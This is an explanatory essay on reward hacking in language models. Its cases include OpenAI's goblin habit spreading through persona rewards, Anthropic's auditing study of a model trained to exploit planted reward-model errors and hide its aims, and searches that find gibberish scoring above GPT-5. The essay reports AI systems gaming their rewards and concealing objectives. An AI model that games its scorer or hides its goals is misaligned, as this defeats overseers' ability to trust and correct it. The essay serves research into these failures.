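OpenAI first measured the habit in November 2025, after it released GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so staff were checking its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked them to include those words. After the release, ChatGPT was using "goblin" 175% more often and "gremlin" 52% more often. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming.

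Both words became more common again with GPT-5.4 in March 2026. This time OpenAI noticed that many of them appeared in responses to users who had chosen "Nerdy", a setting that instructed the model to be an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor". Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

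The instructions included a request for playful language, which explains part of this. But OpenAI had also trained its models with a reward for adopting the Nerdy personality. OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare training answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the Nerdy reward tended to be higher for the answers with those words.

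OpenAI does not say how much higher the scores were. The answers with goblins may also have scored higher because they were more playful throughout, which a reward for playfulness ought to favor. Deleting the goblin and scoring the answer again, as Zhang and colleagues did with bold type, would show how much the word itself raised the score.

Even a small bonus could have had a large effect. Under the KL-penalty formula that may explain the wedding parties, a bonus equal to β, the strength of the penalty, would make a rare word about 2.7 times as common, close to the 175% rise after GPT-5.1. This is only a rough estimate, since OpenAI hasn't said whether it used such a penalty, and the 175% figure compares whole models.

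OpenAI also doesn't say what kind of model produced the "reward signal". It could have been a reward model trained on human comparisons, in which case raters may have enjoyed goblins in Nerdy answers. If it was instead a language model that graded answers against a description of the personality, perhaps no person ever preferred answers with goblins.

### How the goblins spread beyond Nerdy

OpenAI gave the reward only when the model was answering as Nerdy. Yet as creature words became more common in answers given under the Nerdy instructions during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers given without those instructions. To illustrate with invented numbers, if goblins went from 4 to 12 per hundred Nerdy answers, they might have gone from 5 to 15 per ten thousand ordinary answers.

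OpenAI explains the spread as a loop with five steps:

1. The reward favors a playful style.
2. Some of the answers that earn the reward happen to contain a goblin.
3. The model therefore writes more goblins as training continues.
4. Developers reuse some of the model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns by imitation.
5. The model that imitates these examples mentions goblins even more readily.

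The next round of reinforcement learning then starts from a model that already mentions goblins more often, so its answers contain more goblins for the reward to reinforce. Imitation can pass on the habit even without a reward for it, because a model trained on an example answer learns all of it, including a joke that had nothing to do with why somebody selected the answer.

OpenAI found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also found mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, as well as frogs, though most of the frog mentions were justified. This supports the fourth step, but OpenAI doesn't describe any experiment that breaks the loop at one point to see whether the spread stops.

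Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, ran a related experiment on models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models to mention goblins under one set of instructions and then counted goblins under others. One of the 15 sets was the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy instructions. A habit learned under a distinctive persona like this one mostly stayed there, unless the model had first learned it with no persona at all:

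| Goblin training | Answers with goblins, under the persona | Answers with goblins, under other instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Under the persona only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| With no instructions only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| With no instructions, then under the persona | 72.8% | 68.0% |

In the last row, training under the persona raised the rate everywhere else from 46.4% to 68%. Zhao and colleagues think this happens because a model's default character influences all its personas, so changes to the default spread widely. If so, reusing answers with goblins as ordinary examples could have put the habit into ChatGPT's default character, and further Nerdy training would then have strengthened it everywhere. However, the experiment used imitation instead of reinforcement learning, and every training example contained a goblin, so the habit was far stronger than ChatGPT's.

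Reused answers can also affect the reward model if developers include them in the comparisons used to train it. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) tested this with the word "AI". Scorers trained on comparisons from a model biased toward that word scored the answer containing it higher in 62.6% to 96.8% of pairs, depending on the method. Four outside reward models did so in only 12.9% to 30.3% of pairs. But when the outside models scored many sampled answers, those with "AI" had higher average scores, presumably because they were better in other ways. A reward model can therefore help spread a word even when it doesn't reward the word itself.

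### Why GPT-5.5 still had the habit

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and goblins became less common in GPT-5.4's answers. OpenAI also removed the reward that favored them and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never offered the Nerdy setting. When OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked GPT-5.5 to draw a unicorn in typed characters, the result looked more like a goblin, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

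OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's prompt never to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reported that the instruction appeared twice. An instruction like this suppresses a habit without removing it, and OpenAI published a command for running Codex without the instruction. OpenAI gave no figures for a model trained from the start on the filtered data, so it is unclear how well filtering, the more thorough fix, worked.

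### A sign of playfulness that outlived the playfulness

A reward model that favors flattery has learned that people like being flattered, but there is no sign that people in general like goblins. Gizmodo reported that some users complained the word was turning up in "almost every conversation".

A more likely explanation is that goblins accompanied something people did want. Someone who chooses a nerdy, playful mentor wants playful answers, and a goblin metaphor is one way to be playful. Training rewarded the goblins along with the playfulness. After enough training and reuse, goblins appeared on their own in coding answers where nobody had asked for a playful mentor.

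This is a small example of claim 1 of the smiley-face picture. OpenAI wanted playfulness, and the scorer also rewarded mentions of goblins, which often came with it. The wedding parties were at least happy events, but a goblin in a bug report is hardly playful. The case doesn't support claim 2, because the answers were still recognizable as answers, with an odd word in them. It also provides little evidence about the optimum, since OpenAI compared only answers that its models had written.

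Chance probably helped to decide that the word would be "goblin" rather than "wizard". In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026), a small Qwen model rated its own answers from 0 to 9 and was trained on those ratings. Zhong ran this 60 times with the same starting model and the same prompts in the same order, using two wordings of the request for a rating. The runs ended in very different habits. One model wrote of its love for the universe, another wrote like a Party loyalist, another wrote that its draft deserved "a full Band 10/10", and at least one produced hyphenated word salad. Zhong calls this a toy project, and training a model on its own ratings with no stated criteria leaves far more room for variation than rewarding a particular personality.

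### Fifty-two planted errors

In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately gave a model many arbitrary habits. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, they invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make. They had a language model write 522,670 documents about the errors, including memos, chat logs and paper abstracts, all set in a world where an Oxford study had discovered them. They then trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on the documents.

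Most of the errors are odd but perfectly readable:

- Recipes score higher if they contain chocolate, even where it doesn't belong.
- Numbers score higher with a decimal place, as in "Do 15.0 push-ups".
- Any mention of a country scores higher if its population follows in parentheses.

After training on the documents, the researchers trained the model to exploit 47 of the errors, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning with a simulated reward. They left out imitation examples in which any of the other five errors could have come up, and the simulated reward ignored those five. The five included supposed preferences for legal answers that end by urging the reader to call 911 about any crime they have witnessed, and for poems followed by extra rhymes about the task of writing the poem.

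The model exploited the five held-out errors anyway. The table gives the share of answers with a supposedly favored feature, out of those where it could have appeared:

| Stage | 47 trained errors | 5 held-out errors |
|---|---|---|
| Original Claude 3.5 Haiku | 23% | 17% |
| After the documents | 21% | 20% |
| After imitation | 33% | 34% |
| After reinforcement learning | 37% | 45% |

The original model's rates are above zero because some ordinary recipes contain chocolate. Training on the documents alone changed little, but models that skipped the documents and went through the rest of the training exploited the errors much less. The final model seems to have learned a general rule, to write whatever it believes reward models rate highly. It could also apply the rule to errors it had just read about in the prompt. In one test, the prompt included a news article reporting that reward models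 strongly favor code blocks, and the model put a pointless code block into an answer about solar panels.

Marks and colleagues planted all 52 errors, so the study shows how a model learns arbitrary features, but not which features real reward models favor. They left real reward models out of the training because those models penalize answers that exploit these errors. Without them, longer training also made the answers more incoherent.

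Repeated reward and imitation are enough to explain how the goblins spread in ChatGPT's writing, and nothing suggests that ChatGPT had read that its reward favored them. The Anthropic model, by contrast, could adopt a feature that no training example had rewarded, provided it had information about the scorer.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, got a similar result with Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. They trained it on pairs of better and worse answers rather than with reinforcement learning, and it too exploited held-out errors. Its answer to a question about its goals included the fact that "July has 31.0 days". Its explanation of photosynthesis included an efficiency of 3.5% "or roughly 1:28 odds" and ended with documentary recommendations.

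### How many habits are too dull to find?

By April 2026, some users had been noticing the creatures for at least a year, according to Gizmodo. OpenAI measured the habit in November but traced its cause only after releasing GPT-5.4 in March, even though "goblin" is a funny, rare and easily searchable word and ChatGPT is one of the most widely used AI products in the world.

*the goblins are the paperclips*, a forum essay from May 2026, argues that people noticed this habit only because it involved a single noun. Most such habits, it suggests, would be slight changes in formatting, in how confident a model sounds or in how often it uses its tools. The essay concludes that habits probably leak from one training condition to another much more often than the visible cases suggest. The point about visibility is convincing, but the essay doesn't count the hidden cases, and nobody else seems to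 have published a count.

The Anthropic study gives some idea of how hard the search can be. Four teams investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained. The team without access to its training data identified fewer than 15% of the habits in more than 70 hours. Some teams noticed that the model kept citing atomic numbers and countries' populations, and spent time looking for coded messages in them. The three teams with the training data found the errors, but the data included documents that explicitly described them. Such documents would not exist for an accidental habit. On the other hand, the researchers had trained this model to conceal its aims, which made it harder to investigate than ChatGPT.

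Several known biases in real reward models are too dull to draw complaints. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five high-quality reward models and found that they favored the styles of particular language models and that the order of answers influenced them. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) lists redundant whitespace, which users are unlikely to report, among the known biases, and argues that correcting a single bias redirects training pressure elsewhere. Filtering out one habit may therefore encourage another that nobody is watching for.

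Somebody also had to suspect goblins before OpenAI could compare answers with and without them. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a search that doesn't require a suspected habit. It generates possible explanations for a reward model's choices and tests them on altered answers. From 50 pairs of answers, it identified six potential biases in one reward model, including preferences for needless elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and uncertainty expressed in numbers. The search can still miss a habit that none of its explanations mention, such as a fondness for goblins, which few people would have thought to propose.

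## Nonsense text that reward models score above good answers

ChatGPT's goblins were stray words in answers that otherwise made sense, but training against a reward model can also produce text that makes no sense. In a lecture on overoptimization, Lambert lists recurring habits of early chat models and includes an output that reads "Javascript, Javascript, Javascript" and keeps going. Lambert gives no prompt, score or model name, so the example shows that such collapses happen but not how often. Lambert's textbook describes other ways training runs can go "off the rails". The model may switch languages, fill its answers with special characters, or work through a math problem in easy-to-follow steps and reach an extremely wrong answer.

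A bad training run can easily end in repetition. If a reward model gives a small bonus each time a certain token appears, more copies raise the score. A KL penalty does little to stop a repetition that has already begun, because a language model assigns a high probability to a word that has just appeared twenty times in a row. If the starting model gives each further copy a 95% chance, each one adds at most 0.05 nats to the KL divergence, and a hundred add about 5. Most of the penalty comes from the first few copies.

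### Repeated phrases, misplaced words and empty summaries

Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues describe several such failures in detail in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (2022). They trained small translation and summarization models rather than chatbots, so the cases are better evidence of what can go wrong than of what is common today.

In one experiment, a model learned to translate German into English, and its reward came from BLEURT, a scorer trained on experts' ratings of translations. On long passages, the translations became more repetitive as their BLEURT scores rose. BLEURT did not penalize repetition. Translations in which more than 40% of three-word sequences were repeats averaged 42.7, and those with less than 20% averaged 42.3. Only 58 of the 247,157 translations in BLEURT's training data were repetitive. The paper's example of 40% repetition begins with Pip from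 *Great Expectations* and Superman, an adopted child and a foster child, and ends by repeating "and then, you know". Repetition remained a problem even with a strong KL penalty.

A second translation model, from Chinese to English, received a reward for each word based on a scorer's estimate of the chance that an expert would find no error there. Experts had found no error in about 95% of the uses of the rare word "conduct", and the model began to overuse it. Where the correct translation said that a fuss on Facebook had interested a lot of people, the model wrote that "the many persons have been able to conduct attention". In another run the favored token was an ellipsis, which appeared in more than three-quarters of the translations, and in a third the model kept writing "in accordance with". As with "postponees" in OpenAI's summaries, the quirk that took over seems to have been a matter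 of chance. Pang and colleagues suspect that if developers suppressed one such word, the model would start to overuse another that was harder to notice.

A summarization model failed in the opposite direction, with more than 90% of its summaries shrinking to one or two tokens. Its reward was higher when every article in a group supported the summary, and a summary that short can hardly contradict anything. The shortest summary in the scorer's training data had seven tokens, so the data included no nearly empty summaries labeled as bad.

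Pang and colleagues used Sudoku puzzles to measure how badly a scorer can fail outside its training data, since a computer can check whether a completed grid is valid. They trained a scorer to tell valid grids from invalid ones using only grids that ended in 1. It wrongly accepted 1 of 1,000 invalid grids that ended in 1, but 659 of 1,000 that ended in another digit. A model trained to complete grids for this scorer received an average reward above 0.8 out of 1, though fewer than 10% of its grids were valid.

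In a variant, the scorer was trained on a million grids, 500 of which were invalid but labeled "valid". All 500 ended in 7, and no other grid did. The scorer was right on 99.3% of ordinary test grids, so a test on ordinary data would have given its developers almost no warning. But when tested on 1,000 invalid grids that ended in 7, it accepted them all. The model trained against it soon ended about 85% of its grids with a 7, and fewer than 15% of its grids were valid. A model that imitated the same examples got 74.7% right.

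### Gibberish that outscored GPT-5

In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) searched for nonsense exploits in much stronger models than Sudoku scorers and small translation models. Their main target was an 8-billion-parameter reward model from the developer Skywork, built on Meta's Llama 3.1. It ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of how well reward models recognize better answers. The search could leave natural language entirely without penalty.

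The researchers tested eight pieces of nonsense for each of 100 prompts, using GPT-5's answer to the same prompt as the reference answer. They ran two versions of the search (A and B in the table) against this reward model and a sister model built on Qwen.

| | Llama-based reward model | Qwen-based reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of GPT-5's answers | +17.48 | +8.12 |
| Average score of random tokens | −3.42 | −7.94 |
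| Average score of nonsense from search A | +33.64 | +16.86 |
| Average score of nonsense from search B | +43.78 | +14.81 |
| Nonsense from search A that beat GPT-5 | 97.6% | 97.9% |
| Nonsense from search B that beat GPT-5 | 100% | 92.9% |

One prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. For the Llama-based model, search B found nonsense that tells no story and repeats "Enumeration", "Concat" and "BrowserAnimationModule", which look like pieces of computer code, among punctuation and scraps of several languages. It scored 43.75, and GPT-5's story scored 30.63. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that 13-point gap predicts that a person would choose GPT-5's story about once in 500,000 comparisons. Another prompt asked for the worst thing about being a graduate student. The winning text repeats the Czech word for "everything" and a meaningless placeholder from the model's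 vocabulary.

The Qwen-based model made the same kind of mistake by a smaller margin. For the same story request, it gave 15.56 to a text that mixes the German for "now", the Chinese for "tasty" and the term "LoginPage". GPT-5's story scored 14.38, so the formula predicts that about three people in four would prefer the gibberish. On 6 of the 100 prompts, none of the eight texts from search B scored higher than GPT-5's answer.

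Hibbard objected that a recognizer could make the smiley-face mistake only if it missed distinctions that are trivial to humans. These reward models do miss such distinctions, which is the clearest evidence so far for claim 1. The texts also fit claim 2, since no reader would take them for a story or a complaint about graduate school.

The random tokens show that strangeness alone is not enough for a high score. None of the random strings outscored GPT-5 on the Llama-based model, and only 1% did on the Qwen-based one. Search B's texts did no better before training, averaging −18.15 on the Llama-based model, with about 1% outscoring GPT-5. The reward model had learned that nearly all gibberish is bad, roughly as Hibbard would have expected. The exceptions are rare, but an optimizer needs only a few, and Search B found them using only the scores.

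The comparison with GPT-5 exaggerates the advantage of nonsense over readable text, because the nonsense came from a model trained to score well on these reward models and GPT-5 wasn't. A policy trained in the ordinary way against the Llama-based model would presumably also learn to outscore GPT-5, with readable text, but Zhang and colleagues don't report how high such a policy scores. Their result proves that some nonsense scores above good answers, but not that the highest-scoring text is nonsense. If that text is readable, it must score at least as high as the best nonsense, and so at least 13 points above GPT-5's story about the girl and her dog.

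### A score that jumped at the end

The nonsense texts were up to 2,048 tokens long. To test whether they had to be that long to score highly, Zhang and colleagues cut them off at 256-token intervals and scored the shortened versions. They did this only for search A and the Llama-based reward model.

The shortest beginnings of the text scored below zero, and longer ones fluctuated around small positive values. At 1,792 tokens the average was only about +7, well below GPT-5's average. Adding the last 256 tokens raised it above +30. Someone who tested the reward model only on shorter pieces of this text would have concluded that it handled gibberish well.

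Zhang and colleagues suggest that the high score depends on the length of the sequence. Something in the ending might also be the cause, because cutting a text short removes that too. The search method may explain part of the pattern, because it rewarded only finished texts and didn't select for beginnings that score well alone. A limit of 1,792 tokens would have stopped these particular texts, but a search rewarded for texts within that limit might have found others.

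### Exploits in a language model's own writing

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, had already run a search limited to text written by a language model. Starting from a Llama chat model, they looked for answers that one reward model scored high and another scored low. They found a different weakness in each of the three leading reward models they tested. Four people then judged 50 pairs of answers for each method. The search succeeded on a pair if the reward model gave the higher score to the answer that people thought was worse.

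| Reward model | Text it overrated | Success of the search | Success of ordinary overtraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | The user's prompt repeated back | 100% | 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | Gibberish in the middle of a long answer | 83% | 24% |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | Text without punctuation | 79% | 18% |

For the last column, the researchers trained a policy against the reward model for three times the length that gave the best results. In a similar test with a simulated judge, policies trained this way often still wrote good answers with small quirks, such as too much formatting. Ordinary training seldom produces failures as extreme as those in the second column, even when it goes on too long.

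Zhang and colleagues class these exploits as readable, which is fair for a repeated prompt or a page without commas. The Llama-Nemotron case is harder to place, because the gibberish sits inside an answer that is otherwise in plain language. People detected the reward model's mistake in 83% of pairs, while Llama 405B, a much larger language model used as an automatic judge, detected it in 24%. Part of the difference arises because the automatic judge had to prefer the better answer in both orders of presentation. Even so, Bukharin and colleagues think that language models used as judges may misjudge the same texts. A developer who relied on one to check the training could miss gibberish that a person would see at once.

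The weaknesses were mostly specific to each reward model. Exploits found against the Skywork model worked only weakly on the others, and exploits did not transfer between the two Nemotron models at all. This suggests that ensembles of reward models could help. The same study found that strong disagreement between two reward models is a sign of bad text, but mild disagreement is little help in judging quality. The correlation between disagreement and quality was −0.70 on the answers from the search, but only −0.05 on ordinary answers.

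### How far retraining helped

Bukharin and colleagues then used the exploits to repair the reward models. They added about 1,000 of them to the training comparisons, each paired with an ordinary answer labeled as better, and trained a new reward model from scratch. Then they ran the search against the new model and repeated the process. After two rounds, the search no longer found exploits.

The repaired reward models were safer to train against. In the experiments on real preference data, a policy kept improving on its starting point for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model, though its answers at their best were only slightly better. The reward model's accuracy on the original RewardBench test rose from 83.3% to 84.0%. Adding many more than 1,000 exploits made the resulting policy worse, perhaps because the exploits were too similar. The procedure took three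 times as much computing as ordinary training.

This bears on Yudkowsky's argument that nobody would correct a young machine about molecular smileys, because it could not yet make any. A deliberate search produces the equivalent of the smileys early, while people can still label them as wrong, and two rounds of labels were enough to defeat this search. But a search that relies on disagreement between two reward models cannot find text that both overrate. This search also stayed within ordinary writing, so it did not cover Zhang and colleagues' gibberish. They propose retraining on that gibberish as future work.

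### The best and worst one-word answers

A computer can try every one-word answer to find the one that scores highest, whereas with long texts nobody can tell whether a search has found the optimum. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) tested ten public reward models on the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" It scored every token in each model's vocabulary as the answer, about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma 2. The vocabularies include fragments of words and computer code, emoji, blank space and control markers, so many nonsense answers could have scored highest.

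The highest-scoring answer was "love", usually in capitals, for eight of the ten reward models, and "LIFE" and "freedom" for the other two. The space of possible answers is small enough that these optima are known exactly, and a person might well give any of them, which counts against claim 2.

The runners-up are a little stranger. One model's top-scoring words include "sonder", coined in 2012 for the realization that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. In another model's ranking, "disputed" and "opinion" come right after "LIFE" and "LOVE". The oddest list comes from an 8-billion-parameter model built on Llama 3. Its second entry is the control marker that ends a text, which amounts to no answer, and its top twenty include "InterruptedException" and ".Nullable". Most of its entries are still ordinary words such as "happiness" and "life".

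Some tokens also scored well whatever the question was. When Christian and colleagues asked for the worst thing ever instead of the best, "depends", "impossible" and "sonder" scored well on both questions.

The lowest-scoring text varies much more between models. A 2-billion-parameter model gives its lowest scores to words for violence, swear words and slurs. Another model from the same developer gives them mostly to scraps of code, such as ".assertFalse". A third has "airlines" and "semesters" in its bottom twenty, and a fourth has both "Democrats" and "Republicans".

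More troublingly, some models rank "homosexuals" and "blacks" near the very bottom, next to words for crimes. Christian and colleagues suspect that these words appeared mostly in rejected answers when developers trained the models to be harmless. If so, this is the same kind of error as the preference for "conduct" in translations, where a model scored a word by the sentences around it.

To compare the models with people, the researchers used EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two things they rank higher. They had each reward model score more than 7,000 items, which 12,515 users had compared on the site, as the greatest thing, person or concept. On average, two reward models put about 78% of pairs in the same order. A reward model and the website's users agreed on about 65%, where guessing would give 50%. The users ranked "Universe" first, while its average rank among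 the models was 320. Five models scored "Unconditional love" highest, one scored "Sports bra" highest, and another gave its top score to *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a book about minds and mathematics.

The website's users are not a representative sample of humanity, and they also saw pictures, so some of the gap is to be expected. The disagreement among the models is harder to explain, because all ten were public, well regarded and made for much the same purpose. Even so, the top-scoring answer for the greatest thing of all could be compassion or underwear, depending on the model.

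Christian and colleagues also searched for longer answers, using only the 2-billion-parameter model. There are too many 20-token strings to check them all, so the search may have missed higher-scoring ones. For a prompt about the best thing ever, a search that started from a row of x's found "Ultimate answer & undervalued: authentic Love. Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!", with the words about love in bold. For the worst thing ever, another search found "PHD HERE Never measurable, debated,& addressed repeatedly. This famous response WINS!"

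Both sentences are ungrammatical, and no person would write them. But they are recognizably attempts to answer the question, and they contain several exploits that ordinary training produces, such as bold type, friendliness, evasion and self-praise. In these ways they resemble the "pls halp" summaries more than Zhang and colleagues' gibberish, even though the search could have chosen any tokens.

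Length may be part of the reason. A string of 20 tokens from Gemma's vocabulary can take about 10^108 forms, and a string of 2,048 tokens from Llama's can take more than 10^10,000, which leaves far more room for rare mistakes. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different reward models and different kinds of search. Christian and colleagues' study and Bukharin and colleagues' study both include the Skywork model with 27 billion parameters, which allows a closer comparison. Out of 256,000 words, that model scores "LOVE" highest, but in every pair of whole answers that people judged, it scored the worse answer higher.

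## Why exploits found in ordinary training read like human text

Which exploits turn up depends on how the search works as well as on the reward model. The table compares the main cases so far. Its last four columns cover whether the text is fluent, whether it stays on topic, whether people like it and whether the same text appears for every prompt. (RL is reinforcement learning.)

| Case | Source of the score | Search | Fluent | On topic | Liked | Same for every prompt |
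|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "pls halp" summaries | Reward model, human comparisons | RL, weak KL penalty | Partly | Yes | No | One template, varying details |
| Wedding parties | Reward model for positive sentiment | RL, penalty unknown | Yes | Usually | Unclear | Same event |
| "These These These" | Classifier of product reviews | RL, no KL penalty | No | No | Unclear | Almost word for word |
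| Padding, lists, bold type | Reward models | Ordinary training | Yes | Yes | Mildly | No |
| Stock comfort | Reward model, human and AI comparisons | RL for too long | Yes | Partly | Unclear | Stock phrases |
| Flattery | Reward models, user ratings | Ordinary training | Yes | Yes | Often | No |
| Persuasive wrong answers | Reward models or two easy tests | RL | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the error goes unnoticed | No |
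| Goblins | Reward for a "Nerdy" personality | RL and imitation | Yes | Apart from the goblins | Little sign of it | A few recurring words |
| Repetitive translations, "conduct" | Scorers trained on expert ratings | RL, sometimes with a strong KL penalty | Partly | Mostly | Unclear | A few recurring words |
| Repeated prompts, missing punctuation, buried gibberish | Leading reward models | RL that rewards disagreement between two reward models | Mostly | Varies | No | One weakness per reward model |
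| Multilingual nonsense | Leading reward models | RL through a scrambled vocabulary, no KL penalty | No | No | Unclear | Unclear |
| "Love" and other one-word answers | Ten reward models | Every token tried | Yes | Yes | Probably | A few words suit opposite questions |

Only two rows, the "These These These" stories and the multilingual nonsense, contain text that is plainly not language. One was scored by a small classifier and the other by some of the best public reward models, but both searches ran without a KL penalty. When a policy wrote its own text and something kept it near its starting point, people could usually read the result, even if they disliked it.

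Some cases don't fit. Pang and colleagues' translations stayed repetitive under a strong KL penalty, and Huang and colleagues' summarizer ran its words together despite a KL penalty. Bukharin and colleagues found gibberish inside otherwise normal answers from a Llama chat model. The one-word search is the opposite kind of exception, because it could have picked any scrap of code but found "love".

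### A policy can reinforce only what it writes

An answer that the policy never writes gets no score, so training cannot directly reinforce it.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how a trait spreads through a population. In its simplest form, the change in how common a trait is depends on the covariance between the trait and success, which here means reward. Suppose a share p of the policy's answers have some feature and score D points higher on average than the rest. The covariance is then

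p(1 − p)D

If half the answers contain a list, and lists add half a point, this comes to 0.125. On the Llama-based reward model, the best gibberish beat GPT-5's answers by an average of 26.3 points. If one answer in a million is gibberish that scores that much higher, this comes to about 0.00003. If no answer has the feature, p is zero and nothing changes.

The paper illustrates this with a toy policy, a table of probabilities for a limited set of actions. The reward depended only on an action's quality, not on a second trait. That trait became more common when it tended to accompany good actions and rarer when it tended to accompany bad ones. If no action displayed the trait, its frequency could not change. OpenAI similarly explains that the goblins came along with the playfulness that the reward favored.

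The first exploits to spread should therefore be things the starting model already does sometimes, such as writing long answers, using bold type or offering comfort. Most rows of the table fit this.

Zhang and colleagues, who found the multilingual nonsense, had to work around this limit. Their attacking model wrote text that was ordinary by its own standards, but a fixed rule swapped each token for another before the text reached the reward model. In one version, the rule was a random shuffle of the vocabulary, so every "the" might become "Enumeration". In the other, the researchers looked up a Qwen model's token numbers in Llama's vocabulary, where the same numbers generally stand for different tokens. Numbers too high for Llama's vocabulary all became its last entry, which probably explains the meaningless placeholder that recurs in the winning text about graduate school.

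Under such a rule, the policy could produce gibberish as easily as English. About 1% of the shuffled texts outscored GPT-5's answers before any training, so training had high-scoring gibberish to reinforce from the start. The training method was otherwise fairly standard and included the usual limit on how far one update can move the policy, so that limit evidently isn't enough by itself to keep the text readable.

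This explanation accounts for the start of training better than the end, because what the policy samples changes as it learns. OpenAI's summarizer moved about 260 nats from where it started, to a template it would almost never have produced at first. The policy that ended up writing "These These These" also started out writing readable fiction. If the score rises at each step, training can move a policy very far from human text.

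### The KL penalty makes long nonsense expensive

Write b for the weight of the KL penalty, which is the β in the formula for the wedding parties. Under the best possible policy, an exploit becomes more likely than the reference answer only if

extra reward / b > extra improbability in nats

The numbers in this example are partly invented. Suppose a padded answer scores 2 points more than the reference answer and is 10 nats less likely under the starting model. A piece of nonsense scores 26.3 points more and is 2,048 tokens long. If we assume each of its tokens is 5 nats less likely than a token of the reference answer, the nonsense is 10,240 nats less likely.

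| Penalty weight b | Padding: 2/b, which must exceed 10 | Nonsense: 26.3/b, which must exceed 10,240 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 (loses) | 53 (loses) |
| 0.1 | 20 (wins) | 263 (loses) |
| 0.01 | 200 (wins) | 2,630 (loses) |
| 0.002 | 1,000 (wins) | 13,150 (wins) |

The padding wins once b is below 0.2, but the nonsense doesn't win until b is below about 0.0026. A developer could therefore weaken the penalty a lot, and get far more padding, without making the nonsense win.

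The result depends heavily on the assumed 5 nats per token. Nonsense that repeats itself is easier to predict, and at half a nat per token the threshold would be ten times higher, about 0.026. Plain repetition incurs an even smaller penalty, which may be why it is the kind of degenerate text that most often appears despite the penalty.

Without a penalty, the objective would favor the nonsense, but training would still be very unlikely to find it. The starting model is about 10^4,447 times less likely to write that string than the reference answer. Training could not come across it by luck, so the policy would have to reach it through steps that each raised the score. Training did move from low-scoring to higher-scoring gibberish in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, but the policy was already writing gibberish when it began. A policy that starts from good answers may have to pass through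 partly garbled ones that score lower than both the good answers and the nonsense. We can't rely on this, though, because the Llama-Nemotron reward model gave high scores to answers that were partly gibberish.

The best evidence for the penalty's effect is that Ziegler and colleagues' flipped-sign model, which still had a working penalty, wrote fluently, while their model with no penalty produced gibberish. The two models had different scorers, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

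A penalty may also matter less than how far it lets the model move from its starting point. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty in their runs acted like stopping early. If that holds generally, text could stay readable in a short run without a penalty but might become unreadable in a long run with a weak one. Huang and colleagues' summarizer had moved between 50 and 85 nats when the spaces disappeared from its output.

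### Reward models copy what raters like

Wang and colleagues argue that a reward model has to compress everything people care about in an answer into one number. The features that survive are easy to detect and were common in answers people approved of, such as an authoritative tone or neat formatting. A policy can add these more easily than it can improve its reasoning, so training favors them. Compression also gives the same score to answers that differ in ways people care about, so a valid proof and an invented one may score alike.

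The survey adds that strong optimization pushes the policy toward text that the scorer rarely saw in training, where its scores become unreliable. The first part of this account predicts readable exploits, but the second also allows strange ones. Which kind appears would depend on how far optimization pushes the policy, so this account has to be combined with the first two explanations.

The one-word search by Christian and colleagues comes closest to testing the reward models' scoring on its own. It had no policy, no KL penalty and no preference for likely words, and nobody could have stopped it for producing nonsense. Eight of the ten reward models still gave "love" the highest score. What they had learned from human comparisons, or earlier from ordinary text, was enough to make the top-scoring word a sensible one.

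It isn't enough for long texts, where it deters most nonsense but not the rare strings that Zhang and colleagues' search found.

Human taste helps to explain why flattery and lists are so common among exploits, but it doesn't explain every readable exploit. No rater seems to have wanted "conduct" in translations or goblins in coding advice. These words are readable because the policies learned them from human writing.

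### Developers stop the runs that turn to nonsense

Nonsense is easy to notice, so a developer whose chatbot begins repeating one word will probably stop the run, change a setting and start again, with little reason to write about it. Developers can miss flattery and padding, and GPT-4o's flattery reached hundreds of millions of users. The public would therefore see mostly readable exploits even if nonsense were common inside AI companies.

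Several cases show how easily such failures stay hidden. The wedding parties are known only from an anecdote and Christiano's comments, and Lambert's "Javascript" example comes without details. Ziegler and colleagues' flipped-sign model finished training only because everyone was asleep. Singhal and colleagues found that answers grew longer in every set-up where training worked, but this finding doesn't cover the set-ups where training failed.

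But researchers who overtrain models on purpose have good reason to report any nonsense text they find. Bukharin and colleagues' overtrained policies usually failed to exploit the reward models at all. Discarded runs therefore can't account for the whole pattern.

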